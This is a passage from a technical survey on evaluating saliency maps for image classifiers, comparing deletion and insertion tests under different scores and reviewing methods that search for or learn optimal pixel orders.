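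Some published AUCs cannot have come from probabilities, because the area under a curve of probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a deletion AUC of −0.899 and an insertion AUC of 1.514 for its own method on CIFAR-10, and an insertion AUC of 1.116 on ImageNet. Logits or a rescaled score could produce such values. The paper uses the same replacement values as Petsiuk and colleagues, but readers cannot directly compare its AUCs with theirs.

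### Three maps in three different orders

An example shows how much the scores can disagree. A two-class classifier gives the intact image log-odds of 6. Pixels are then removed in three stages, in the order given by each of three maps, A, B and C. A lower mean is better for every score. The means exclude the intact image, whose score is the same for all three maps.

| Map | Log-odds by stage | Probability by stage | Mean log-odds | Mean probability | Accuracy |
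|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.731, 0.622, 0.550 | 0.567 | 0.634 | 1 |
| B | 4, −0.5, −1 | 0.982, 0.378, 0.269 | 0.833 | 0.543 | 0.333 |
| C | 5, 4, −0.2 | 0.993, 0.982, 0.450 | 2.933 | 0.808 | 0.667 |

The maps rank, from best to worst, A, B, C by mean log-odds; B, A, C by mean probability; and B, C, A by accuracy.

Map A's first batch contains most of the evidence, and deleting it lowers the log-odds from 6 to 1, but the prediction never changes, so A scores best on log-odds and worst on accuracy. Deleting map B's first batch lowers the log-odds by only 2, but deleting its second changes the prediction. With map C, the classifier stays confident for two stages, and then the log-odds just cross the threshold, which is enough for C to beat A on accuracy.

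All of these orders are calculated correctly. A tester has reason to prefer map A if they want to find the most evidence soonest, or map B if they want to overturn the decision soonest. The raw logit could give yet another order, because log-odds of 4 can come from logits of 4 and 0 or from logits of 104 and 100.

### Log-odds: turning one digit into another

Shrikumar and colleagues designed a test in which the log-odds between two classes are the natural score. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST to 99.2% accuracy, then asked which pixels to erase to turn a digit of one class into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6.

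An attribution method first scores every pixel twice, once for the original class $o$ and once for the target class $t$. The tester subtracts the second score from the first and sorts the pixels by the difference. A pixel comes early if it supports an 8 and counts against a 3. The tester erases the pixels in this order, stopping at 157, which is 20% of the image, or earlier if no pixels with a positive difference remain. The result is the change in log-odds:

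$$\Delta = (S_o - S_t)_{\text{intact}} - (S_o - S_t)_{\text{erased}}$$

A larger change is better. The change is measured once, after all the erasing, so there is no curve. Adjusting for the average over all classes has no effect here, since it subtracts the same amount from a pixel's two scores.

They ran the test on 1,000 images of the original class and published the results as boxplots. DeepLIFT did better than the other methods that send a signal back through the network, but only when it used the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. It did worse with an older rule. Integrated Gradients did about as well as multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards negative gradients and so loses evidence against a class.

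The test is good at checking whether a map distinguishes between two classes. A map that highlights every stroke of the 8 would score badly, because most of those strokes also belong to a 3. But because the cut-off is zero, two methods may erase different numbers of pixels from the same image, so a method can score higher by giving more pixels a positive difference. Erasing can also only remove ink, so the test is limited to pairs such as 8 and 3, where one digit roughly contains the other.

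Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, repeated the 8-to-3 test with the same network. Their method, SHAP, is based on Shapley values, which give each pixel its average effect over all the orders in which pixels could be added. They compared SHAP with LIME and with an older and a newer version of DeepLIFT and found that the methods closer to Shapley values changed the log-odds more.

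This is weak evidence for SHAP, because the comparison used only 20 random images. The methods also explained different quantities. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained an adjusted form of the logits, while SHAP and LIME explained the network's output after softmax. Log-odds are differences of logits, so the score is closer to what DeepLIFT explained. This mismatch is therefore unlikely to account for SHAP's advantage.

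Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) report numerical results for a similar test in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. Their method, FullGrad, adds the contributions of the network's bias terms to the usual gradient map. The standard version takes absolute values, and they also tried a version that keeps the signs. The table below shows the results of the digit test and a second MNIST test, in which they removed the least important pixels and measured the relative change in the network's output.

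| Map | Change in log-odds, 8 to 3 (higher is better) | Relative change in output with 90% of pixels removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 1.41 ± 8.21 | 1.12 ± 0.42 |
| Gradient | 11.92 ± 17.99 | 0.88 ± 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.81 ± 20.11 | 0.44 ± 0.33 |
| FullGrad, absolute values | 8.26 ± 21.44 | 0.55 ± 0.30 |
| FullGrad, signed | 12.93 ± 18.20 | 0.63 ± 0.27 |

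Every spread in the digit test is larger than its mean. A change of 12.93 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 400,000, but many images must have changed far less than that or in the wrong direction. If the spreads are standard deviations over 1,000 images, as many as the DeepLIFT test used, signed FullGrad's lead of 1.0 over the plain gradient has a standard error of about 0.8 and could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 4.7 over FullGrad with absolute values would be more than five times the standard error. The larger gap makes sense because the task depends on distinguishing evidence for a 3 from evidence against it.

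The second test reverses the order of the two FullGrad versions and puts Integrated Gradients first. It also removes different pixels, so these changes can't be attributed to the score. Integrated Gradients has a further advantage in this test. With a black reference image, it gives every black pixel an importance of exactly zero, so the pixels it ranks lowest are mostly background, and replacing black with black changes nothing. With half of the pixels removed, the output for Integrated Gradients changed by 0 ± 0.

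Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) object in *c-Eval* that the log-odds test came without a detailed analysis and works only on small greyscale images such as MNIST digits. The second objection applies only to the task, since erasing pixels can't turn a photograph of a dog into one of a cat. A tester can calculate the log-odds score for any image and any two classes.

Vu and colleagues instead propose measuring the smallest change to the pixels outside an explanation needed to alter the prediction. On images of 4s, 8s and 9s, this measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order as the log-odds test, except for DeepLIFT on 4s and 8s. The exception matters because DeepLIFT had ranked first in the log-odds test.

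### Accuracy: positive and negative perturbation

Accuracy is a common score for vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests from earlier work on these networks, both of which use accuracy as the score. The positive test deletes the most relevant pixels first (MoRF), so a smaller area under the curve is better. The negative test deletes the least relevant pixels first (LeRF), so a larger area is better. "Positive" and "negative" refer to which end of the ranking is deleted first, not to the signs of the pixel scores.

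Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, used accuracy to test whether classifiers that are robust to noise are also easier to explain. They used three CIFAR-10 classifiers: an ordinary ResNet-18 (84% validation accuracy), a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images (70%), and a Bayesian network that tracks the uncertainty of its calculations (68%).

For each of six attribution methods, they replaced pixels with the mean of each colour channel in steps of 5%, from 0 to 45% of the image, and recorded the accuracy over 5,000 images at each of the ten levels. An accuracy of 50% then has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the curves are precise even though each image contributes only a 0 or a 1 at each level.

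Every method except Grad-CAM did better than a random ordering on this test, but the ranking of the methods varied with the classifier. Guided backpropagation came first on the noise-trained network but fourth on the ordinary one, where Integrated Gradients came first. Nielsen and colleagues also propose a measure called EvalAttAI, which adds a small multiple of the map to the image several times instead of removing pixels. It also uses accuracy as the score.

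### The same maps under probability and accuracy

To isolate the effect of the score, a study has to keep the maps and the altered images fixed. Schinagl and colleagues come close to this. For the same maps of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, their tables report deletion and insertion AUCs, which use probability, and the results of the positive and negative tests, which use accuracy.

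The deletion and positive tests both remove the highest-ranked pixels. The insertion and negative tests also use the same images as each other, because adding the top 30% of pixels to a blank canvas gives the same picture as blanking the lowest-ranked 70% of the original. If the stages and the replacement value match, the tests in each pair differ only in their score.

The table shows six of the ten maps for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, each explaining the class the model predicted. AHA is Schinagl and colleagues' new attribution method, with or without three steps of adjustment to each image. TIS removes subsets of the transformer's patches and measures the effect, and MDA searches for a good order of patches separately for each image. All figures are averages over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements.

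| Map | Deletion (probability, lower is better) | Positive (accuracy, lower is better) | Insertion (probability, higher is better) | Negative (accuracy, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, adjusted | 0.1261 | 0.1600 | 0.6080 | 0.7224 |
| AHA | 0.1471 | 0.1907 | 0.5649 | 0.6703 |
| TIS | 0.1702 | 0.2144 | 0.6094 | 0.7181 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1897 | 0.2426 | 0.5542 | 0.6567 |
| MDA | 0.1973 | 0.2511 | 0.5939 | 0.7043 |
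| Grad-CAM | 0.2337 | 0.2930 | 0.5294 | 0.6328 |

The deletion and positive columns rank the maps in the same order. This holds for all ten maps, for ViT-B/16, a second transformer with smaller patches, and for maps of the true class as well as the predicted one. The insertion and negative perturbation rankings agree closely but not perfectly. In the table, TIS is first on insertion by 0.0014, and the adjusted AHA is first on negative perturbation by 0.0043.

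The differences are larger for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The adjusted AHA is second to Grad-CAM on insertion, counting Grad-CAM and HiResCAM as one because they tie. On the negative test it falls to fourth, behind two other relatives of Grad-CAM. One of them, Ablation-CAM, has a lower insertion AUC than the adjusted AHA (0.589 against 0.608) but slightly higher accuracy (0.788 against 0.784). Its maps kept the predicted class in first place a little more often, but with a lower probability.

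Averaging over the three replacement values also hides some disagreements. With black as the only replacement value on ViT-B/16, the unadjusted AHA beats TIS on deletion (0.1195 against 0.1205) but loses to it on the positive test (0.1489 against 0.1474). On ConvNeXt, black pixels reverse the order of Grad-CAM++ and Ablation-CAM. Most of these reversals involve margins small enough to treat as ties.

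Probability and accuracy gave nearly the same ranking here, unlike in the three-map example, probably because there were many more images. Accuracy scores each image as 0 or 1 and probability scores it as a fraction, but over 50,000 images the two averages are similar. The agreement is not independent evidence that the leading maps are faithful, since both scores come from the same runs of the classifier on the same altered images. It also may not extend to log-odds, which the tables leave out and which can differ much more from the other scores.

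Accuracy in the predicted-class tables probably means agreement with the network's original prediction. Some of the areas under the curves for ConvNeXt are above 0.85, even though the curves include stages with most of the image gone, and nearly all the figures are higher than those for the true class. These results would be hard to explain if every image the network misclassified counted as wrong from the start.

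### Averaging over images

Probability and accuracy lie between 0 and 1, so no single image can affect their averages much, but log-odds are unbounded. Suppose deleting the pixels that one map ranks highest leaves nine images out of ten with log-odds of 3 and the tenth with −40. The mean log-odds are −1.3, although nine predictions have not changed and the mean probability is still 0.86. With a second map, all ten images end up with log-odds of −1. If there are only two classes, every prediction has changed, and the mean probability has fallen to 0.27. The second map still gets the worse log-odds score, because its mean of −1 is higher than −1.3.

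The median avoids this problem, and so does a boxplot, which shows both the median and the spread. The large spreads in the digit test of Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the choice between mean and median could matter in practice. It also matters whether the averaging happens before or after the conversion to log-odds. In the example, the mean of the first map's log-odds is −1.3, but converting its mean probability of 0.86 into log-odds gives about 1.8.

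In single-precision arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17, and the formula $\log (P/(1-P))$ then divides by zero. Calculating the log-odds directly from the logits avoids this.

### Dividing by the starting score

A plain average of drops in probability gives more weight to images on which the classifier was confident, because their probabilities can fall further. An image that goes from 0.9 to 0.45 contributes 0.45, and one that goes from 0.4 to 0.2 contributes 0.2, although both lose half their probability. Dividing each image's curve by its starting value makes the two count equally. Average Drop, which Schinagl and colleagues also report, does something similar with a single altered image, made by multiplying every pixel by its score in the saliency map.

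Dividing by the starting probability causes problems when that probability is small. If the tester explains the true class and the classifier gave it a probability of only 0.02, a rise to 0.1 counts as a fivefold increase and can cancel out large drops on several other images. Leaving out images below a minimum starting probability would help, but the test would then cover only the easier cases.

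Dividing the change in a logit by its starting value makes little sense, because adding a constant to every logit alters the result but not the probabilities. A fall from 10 to 5 is a loss of half, but if the classifier's logits were all larger by 10, the same fall would be from 20 to 15, a loss of a quarter. In their pixel-removal tests, Srinivas and Fleuret divide the change in output by the starting output and take the absolute value, so a rise counts the same as a fall. The output was probably a logit, since their random ordering has an average change of 1.12, or 112%, and a probability that starts high cannot change by more than 100%.

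Log-odds have a meaningful zero, where the two outcomes are equally likely, but dividing by a starting value near zero is still unsafe. Subtracting the starting value works better, and the DeepLIFT test does this by reporting the change in log-odds.

### Comparing classifiers

Two classifiers can make the same decisions with different confidence. If one classifier's logits are all twice another's, both rank the classes identically for every image, so their accuracy curves are the same. The first classifier's log-odds are twice as large. Its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1, and this difference can change which saliency map scores best.

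The maps A, B and C from the earlier example show the effect. The table gives their mean probabilities after multiplying all the log-odds by a factor:

| Factor | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.514 | 0.520 | 0.572 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.543 | 0.808 | B, A, C |
| 5 | 0.883 | 0.361 | 0.756 | B, C, A |

With a factor of 0.1, probability gives the same ranking as log-odds, because probability is almost linear in log-odds near zero. With a factor of 5, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, and the ranking is the same as for accuracy. So a ranking by probability depends partly on the classifier's confidence, even if its decisions and the maps stay the same.

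Accuracy is safer for comparing classifiers, but it depends on each classifier's accuracy on intact images and its robustness to missing pixels. Nielsen and colleagues therefore rescaled their accuracies so that deleting pixels in random order always gave a score of 1.

The rescaling doesn't remove every difference. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 10%. Suppose a random ordering leaves one classifier at 60% and a map lowers that to 30%, while for another classifier the map lowers it from 20% to 10%. Both ratios are 0.5, but the second classifier is already reduced to guessing and can barely fall further, while the first could still drop to 10%, a sixth of its random-ordering accuracy. After rescaling, Nielsen and colleagues found no consistent sign in any test that one of the three classifiers was easier to explain with every attribution method.

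### Which score for which question

In the earlier example of a network that classifies breast MRI scans, a doctor who asks why it chose "malignant" over "benign" needs the log-odds between those two classes and a map that compares them. The probability of "malignant" would also reflect changes in the third class, "lesion-free". If the doctor wants to know whether the highlighted region was enough to decide the diagnosis, the better score is whether the prediction changes when the region is deleted.

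Someone developing an attribution method that explains a logit can score it with the log-odds or with the logit minus the class average. Both show whether the top-ranked pixels contain the evidence, even when the classifier is too confident for its probability to change much. The median over images is a safer summary than the mean.

The ImageNet results suggest that the choice between probability and accuracy matters little for deletion when ranking several attribution methods on one classifier with tens of thousands of images. With a few hundred images, probability has an advantage because each image contributes a continuous value rather than a 0 or a 1. For comparing different classifiers, agreement with the original prediction is the better score to start with, along with a random deletion order for each classifier and a stopping point well before either classifier is reduced to guessing.

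Each run of the classifier produces every logit, so a tester who saves them all at each stage can calculate all four scores afterwards instead of choosing one in advance. The extra scores add little computation, because running the classifier takes nearly all of it. Others can also use the saved logits to check whether a published ranking depends on the score.

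## Which pixel order scores best: mathematical results and direct optimisation

A deletion test uses a saliency map only for its pixel order. The best score any map can get is therefore the score of the best order, and a tester can search for that order without an attribution method.

Let $F(D)$ be the classifier's score after the tester has replaced the pixels in the set $D$. An order removes pixel $\pi_1$ first, then $\pi_2$ and so on, so the pixels missing at stage $k$ are $D_k = \{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k\}$. The intact image and the fully replaced image are the same for every order. For an image with $d$ pixels, the order with the lowest deletion AUC is therefore the one that solves

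$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{d-1} F(D_k)$$

The pixels of a 224 by 224 image can be ordered in too many ways to try them all, since the number of possible orders has more than 214,000 digits. Cutting the image into 16 patches leaves about 21 trillion orders but only 65,536 different altered images, because each patch is either intact or replaced. A program can record the score of each altered image and use these scores to find the best order exactly, working from small sets of replaced patches to large ones. However, each extra patch doubles the number of images, so this method is infeasible for the 196 patches of a 14 by 14 grid.

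*Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* (Wang and Wang, 2024) proves that finding the best-scoring pixel order is NP-hard in general, by relating it to the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The best order is still easy to find for some classifiers.

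### Insertion is deletion in reverse

Suppose that a tester deletes pixels in the order $\pi$, and then starts again from the fully replaced image and inserts them in the opposite order. After $j$ insertions, the image contains the last $j$ pixels of $\pi$ and lacks the first $d-j$. The deletion test produced exactly this image after $d-j$ removals. The insertion curve is therefore the deletion curve read from right to left, and the two areas are equal:

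$$\text{insertion AUC}(\text{reversed } \pi) = \text{deletion AUC}(\pi)$$

In the earlier example with three regions, deleting A, B and C in turn gave the probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Inserting C, B and A into the empty image gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

Wang and Wang state as a theorem that inserting the most relevant pixels first is equivalent to deleting the least relevant first. A map's insertion AUC is therefore the area under its LeRF curve, and its insertion AUC minus its deletion AUC is, up to a constant factor, the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) also shows that this difference averages zero over random orders, however the inputs interact, so the average for random maps is a natural zero for the scale.

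These results require both tests to use the same replacement value. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with black but insert pixels into a blurred image, so the altered images in one test have no counterparts in the other. A random order also no longer averages zero. For example, if the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.3 when the whole image is blurred but 0 when it is black, the insertion curve starts 0.3 above where the deletion curve ends.

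The equality relates the insertion score of one pixel order to the deletion score of the reverse order, so a single map's two scores can still carry different information. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write that a map's insertion and deletion areas add up to 1 when both use the same replacement. This is true of their version of the deletion test, which removes the least important pixels first and plots 1 minus the score, but not of the usual version, which removes the most important pixels first.

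### When one order is best at every stage

For each number $n$, some set of $n$ pixels lowers the score most when removed. Suppose these sets are nested, so that the best single pixel belongs to the best pair, the best pair belongs to the best set of three, and so on. Then deleting pixels in the order they join the sets removes the best set at every stage. No other order can give a lower score at any stage, so this order has the lowest deletion AUC.

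Møller and colleagues apply the same argument to insertion, using the best sets of pixels to keep instead of the best sets to remove. They call the nesting condition monotonicity and concede that it is "arguably unrealistic for many real world models".

Redundant evidence is enough to break it. Suppose that a classifier recognises an animal by an ear, A, and two eyes, B and C, and that one eye is nearly as good as two. The scores are:

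| Regions removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| A | 0.7 |
| B or C | 0.8 |
| A and one of the eyes | 0.6 |
| B and C | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.1 |

The best single region to remove is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no order can start with both the best region and the best pair. The next table compares the possible orders, leaving out those that only swap the two eyes. Both tests take the most important region first and use the same replacement.

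| Order | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.600 | 0.533 |
| B, A, C | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| B, C, A | 0.533 | 0.600 |

The best order for deletion puts both eyes first. The best order for insertion is eye, ear, eye, because a second eye adds little once the first is in place. That order is the worst for deletion. If the deletion test stops after one removal, the best order puts the ear first.

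A greedy search, which at each step removes the region that lowers the score most, also removes the ear first. Its AUC is 0.600, worse than the optimum of 0.533.

### Linear classifiers

In a linear classifier, every pixel adds its own amount to the logit, whatever the other pixels are:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) work out the best pixel order for this case under two kinds of replacement, using the logit as the test's score.

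If the tester replaces pixels with zero, removing pixel $i$ lowers the logit by $w_i x_i$. The best order then sorts the pixels by weight times value, largest first. To see why, take any order in which pixel $p$ comes just before pixel $q$, and swap them. Only one altered image changes, the one between the two removals, which now lacks $q$ instead of $p$. Its logit changes by

$$w_p x_p - w_q x_q$$

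If $q$ has the larger product, this is negative and the swap lowers the area. Every order that isn't sorted contains such a pair, so only a sorted order can be optimal.

Several attribution methods produce this order in a linear classifier. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives $w_i x_i$ directly, as do occlusion with black and Integrated Gradients with a black reference image. RISE averages the scores of the masked images that keep pixel $i$. If its masks keep every other pixel half the time, the average is

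$$b + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j x_j + \tfrac{1}{2} w_i x_i$$

The first two terms are the same for every pixel, so only $w_i x_i$ affects the order.

The second kind of replacement adds random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to each pixel's value. The noise averages ½, so altering pixel $i$ changes the expected logit by $w_i/2$. This change doesn't depend on the pixel's original value, so the best order depends only on the weights. A plain gradient map contains these weights if it keeps their signs.

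In this case, the smallest weights have to come first to keep the area low, because noise with a positive average raises the logit most where the weight is largest. Picard and colleagues make a sign error and put the largest weights first, which would be right for noise between −1 and 0. With noise that averages zero, every order has the same expected area.

For example, suppose an image has three pixels. Pixel A has weight 2 and value 0.9, B has weight 5 and value 0.2, and C has weight 1 and value 0.6. With $b = 0$, the products of weight and value are 1.8, 1.0 and 0.6, and the logit for the intact image is 3.4.

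| Order | Logits, zero replacement | Area | Expected logits, added noise | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (weight times value) | 3.4, 1.6, 0.6, 0 | 1.30 | 3.4, 4.4, 6.9, 7.4 | 5.57 |
| B, A, C (largest weight first) | 3.4, 2.4, 0.6, 0 | 1.57 | 3.4, 5.9, 6.9, 7.4 | 6.07 |
| C, A, B (smallest weight first) | 3.4, 2.8, 1.0, 0 | 1.83 | 3.4, 3.9, 4.9, 7.4 | 4.73 |

The order C, A, B has the highest area of the three orders when zeros replace the deleted pixels and the lowest when noise replaces them, although the classifier and the image are the same.

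The rule extends to any fixed replacement. If the tester sets pixel $i$ to $r_i$, the logit falls by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, and the best order sorts pixels by that amount. Integrated Gradients assigns pixel $i$ this same score when its reference image has the value $r_i$ at that pixel. For a linear classifier, Integrated Gradients is therefore optimal whenever its reference image matches the replacement, but may not be otherwise. Picard and colleagues conclude that the dependence on replacement values is inherent in the test, and they also find it in deep networks.

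### From the logit to the probability

Hama and colleagues show that the best order stays the same if the score is an increasing function of a sum like the one above. Logistic regression, the standard example, turns a linear score into the probability of one of two classes. A lower linear score always means a lower probability, so the order that minimises the linear score at every stage also minimises the probability.

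With three or more classes this can fail, even if every logit is linear. Suppose a class's logit is 5 ahead of each of two rivals. Removing pixel A cuts both leads by 1.9, while removing B or C cuts only the lead over the first rival, by 2.3. A is the best single pixel to remove, since it lowers the class's probability to 0.917, against 0.931 for B or C. But the best pair again leaves out the best single pixel, because removing B and C lowers the probability to 0.596, against 0.669 for A and one of the others.

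Hama and colleagues track such effects by splitting the area into separate effects and interactions. The interaction of B and C is the change from removing both, minus the changes from removing each alone. In the ear-and-eyes example, removing both eyes lowers the score by 0.6 and removing either one alone lowers it by 0.1, so the interaction is −0.4. It affects the deletion curve only once the second eye is removed, so a good deletion order removes all of such a group early.

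Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, instead share each interaction equally among the pixels involved, so sorting by Shapley value is not always optimal. In a counterexample by Hama and colleagues, three inputs raise the output by 3, 2 and 1, but the first two overlap, so together they add less than 5. If the overlap is 1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. The area, measured by summing the outputs after each input is added, is 11 in that order, and higher is better. Adding the third input before the second raises the area to 11.5, because the second adds only 0.5 once the first is in place. Sorting by Shapley value can be suboptimal only when there are at least three inputs.

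### A pixel with no link to the label

An order can be optimal for deletion and still rank highly a pixel that says nothing about the class. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, demonstrate this with two features. The label $z$ is either 1 or −1. The first feature is the label plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone:

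$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The second feature is a suppressor variable. On its own, it predicts the label no better than guessing, but subtracting it from the first feature removes the noise and gives the label exactly. In a photograph, a patch of wall might be a suppressor if it shows how bright the lighting is and the classifier uses it to correct the brightness of an object.

If $z = 1$ and $\eta = -2$, the features are −1 and −2, and the classifier correctly outputs their difference, 1. Replacing the second feature with zero changes the output from 1 to −1, so the classifier makes a mistake. With $\eta = 0.5$, the same deletion raises the output from 1 to 1.5. Deleting a suppressor can therefore raise or lower the score for the class, depending on the image.

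Wilming and colleagues average over all cases. They use a more general version, in which the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier then has weights $\alpha$ and $-\alpha c s_1/s_2$, where $\alpha$ scales the weight vector to length 1. They set one weight to zero, which has the same effect as replacing that feature with zero, and measure how much the mean squared error rises. For the suppressor, the rise is

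$$\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$$

This is above zero whenever the noise is correlated. With $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, it is about 0.25, compared with 1.02 for the informative feature. Like deletion AUC, this measure is based on the effect of removing a feature, but it differs in counting errors in both directions over many cases.

They regard the result as a fault because they define an important feature as one statistically associated with the label. They worry, for example, that a pathologist who sees a highlighted region in a tissue image may conclude that the region has something to do with the disease.

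The obvious reply is that the classifier does use the suppressor, since the suppressor has a nonzero weight and the classifier's predictions get worse without it. If a faithful map shows what the classifier used, a map that left out the suppressor would be wrong. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues also distinguish what a model has learned from how useful a feature is in the data, and treat attribution as describing what the model has learned.

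The reply is a convincing defence of deletion as a test of faithfulness. It doesn't help the pathologist, who needs a different method to find which parts of the tissue are associated with the disease. Some of the methods that Wilming and colleagues examine give the suppressor zero importance, but they need the statistics of the training data as well as the classifier.

### Searching for the best order, image by image

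No formula gives the best pixel order for a deep network, but a computer can search for a good one. Wang and Wang built TRACE to do this, mainly to study the deletion test itself. Searching for the best order avoids a problem with earlier studies, which judged the test's settings by running a few attribution methods and so reached conclusions that depended on the methods chosen.

TRACE usually works on square patches. Its simpler version, a greedy search, tries every remaining patch at each step and removes the one that lowers the score most. This takes about 19,000 runs of the classifier per image for 196 patches, and would take more than a billion for single pixels.

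The main version uses simulated annealing. It starts with a complete order, then repeatedly swaps two patches and compares the areas before and after. It keeps swaps that help. It also accepts some that don't, so that it can escape orders that no single swap would improve, but it does this less often as the search goes on. Unlike the greedy version, it can also optimise the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves, which depends on the whole order at once.

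Wang and Wang report that even the greedy version clearly outscores existing attribution methods. They describe TRACE's results as almost optimal. This claim is partly empirical, because they cannot calculate the true optimum for an image with many patches.

### Training a network to produce the order

A search has to start from scratch for every image. Two groups have instead trained a network to produce a good order directly. This is difficult because training needs useful gradients, which sorting doesn't provide. A tiny change in a pixel's score usually leaves the order unchanged, but occasionally it abruptly swaps two pixels.

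AHA, from Schinagl and colleagues, replaces the sort with a smooth approximation. It averages the map over the squares of a grid and compares each square's score with a list of evenly spaced target values, one for each rank. Repeated rescaling turns these comparisons into a table showing how strongly each square belongs to each rank. AHA uses this table to build masks that partly fade squares in or out. The network is trained to lower the deletion AUC and raise the insertion AUC, which AHA estimates from 16 stages per image.

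A few more training steps can then adapt it to a single image. The table shows its results for ViT-B/16, averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. TIS and MDA are the two patch-based methods from the earlier comparison, and MDA also optimises the deletion and insertion scores. Average Drop is the percentage fall in probability when the map is used to dim the image, and lower is better.

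| Map | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Average Drop | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, adjusted in three steps | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 12.5 | 0.547 |
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 15.9 | 0.016 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 11.2 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.1556 | 0.6112 | 48.7 | 13.645 |

The adjusted AHA does best on both scores it optimises, but TIS is slightly better on Average Drop. MDA does far worse than the others on Average Drop, although it matches the unadjusted AHA on insertion.

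In Ra-NEM, a method by Møller and colleagues, a small network scores every pixel using the classifier's internal layers. During training, Ra-NEM adds random noise to the scores, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise. It then runs the classifier on the altered image and adjusts the small network to raise the probability of the classifier's original prediction. Ra-NEM picks $k$ at random, so the small network is trained to find good sets of every size. Ra-NEM either keeps or fully replaces each pixel, but training uses the gradient of a smooth version of this mask.

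This works because the average score over randomly chosen stages is an unbiased estimate of the whole area. Under the bound derived in the paper, about 740 random stages are enough to estimate one map's area to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many pixels the image has. Ra-NEM uses only six per image and relies on averaging over 10,000 training images.

The training always keeps the top-ranked pixels, so it optimises insertion, or equivalently LeRF deletion, while AHA trains on both directions. The difference matters when pixels interact, as those in the ear and the eyes do.

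The table shows insertion AUC minus deletion AUC for 1,000 ImageNet images. Deletion replaces pixels with black, and insertion starts from a blurred image. NEMt is an earlier method with a similar design that searches for one small set of sufficient pixels instead of ranking all of them.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE | NEMt | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.505 | 0.397 |
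| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.440 | 0.332 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.304 | 0.313 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.443 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM scores best on three of the four classifiers and takes at most about 0.005 seconds per image, compared with at least 9 seconds for RISE. On VGG16 it ranks fifth of the nine methods. RISE beats it by 0.137 on that classifier without optimising the score, so Ra-NEM's order must be well short of the optimum. Møller and colleagues suspect that the small network sometimes highlights the wrong region because it predicts the map without testing it on the classifier.

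The table also slightly overstates Ra-NEM's lead on ResNet50. Five more training runs with the same settings gave scores from 0.581 to 0.602, below the 0.607 in the table but still above RISE.

TRACE optimised these curves directly in 2024, and AHA appeared some months before Ra-NEM, though Ra-NEM describes itself as the first known work to optimise them directly.

### Does the best score mean a faithful map?

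If deletion measures faithfulness, the order with the best deletion score should be the most faithful. Wang and Wang accept this and call TRACE's result the principled explanation of how deleting features affects the prediction. As a claim about the effects of deletion only, this is true almost by definition. It is harder to tell whether the order also shows what the classifier used in the intact image.

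Møller and colleagues make the best case that it does. They argue that the curves are a widely accepted measure, and that a good curve means keeping the prediction as accurate as possible for any given number of pixels. They also vary the replacement and the number of pixels during training to try to stop the network from exploiting one particular setting.

Some of their results support them. On ConvNeXt, a version of Ra-NEM trained only with noise scored 0.465 when tested with black and blur, almost the same as the 0.468 for the version trained on all three. The advantage should have disappeared if the training had mainly found ways to exploit noise. Ra-NEM also did well on a test outside its training objective. On ResNet50, blacking out pixels in Ra-NEM's order changed the predicted class after only 16.8% of the image, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients.

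Another of their checks is weaker. After they scrambled the classifier's weights, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones, so the maps depend on the classifier. But Ra-NEM's network reads the classifier's internal layers, so scrambling the weights would disrupt its output whether or not the original maps were faithful.

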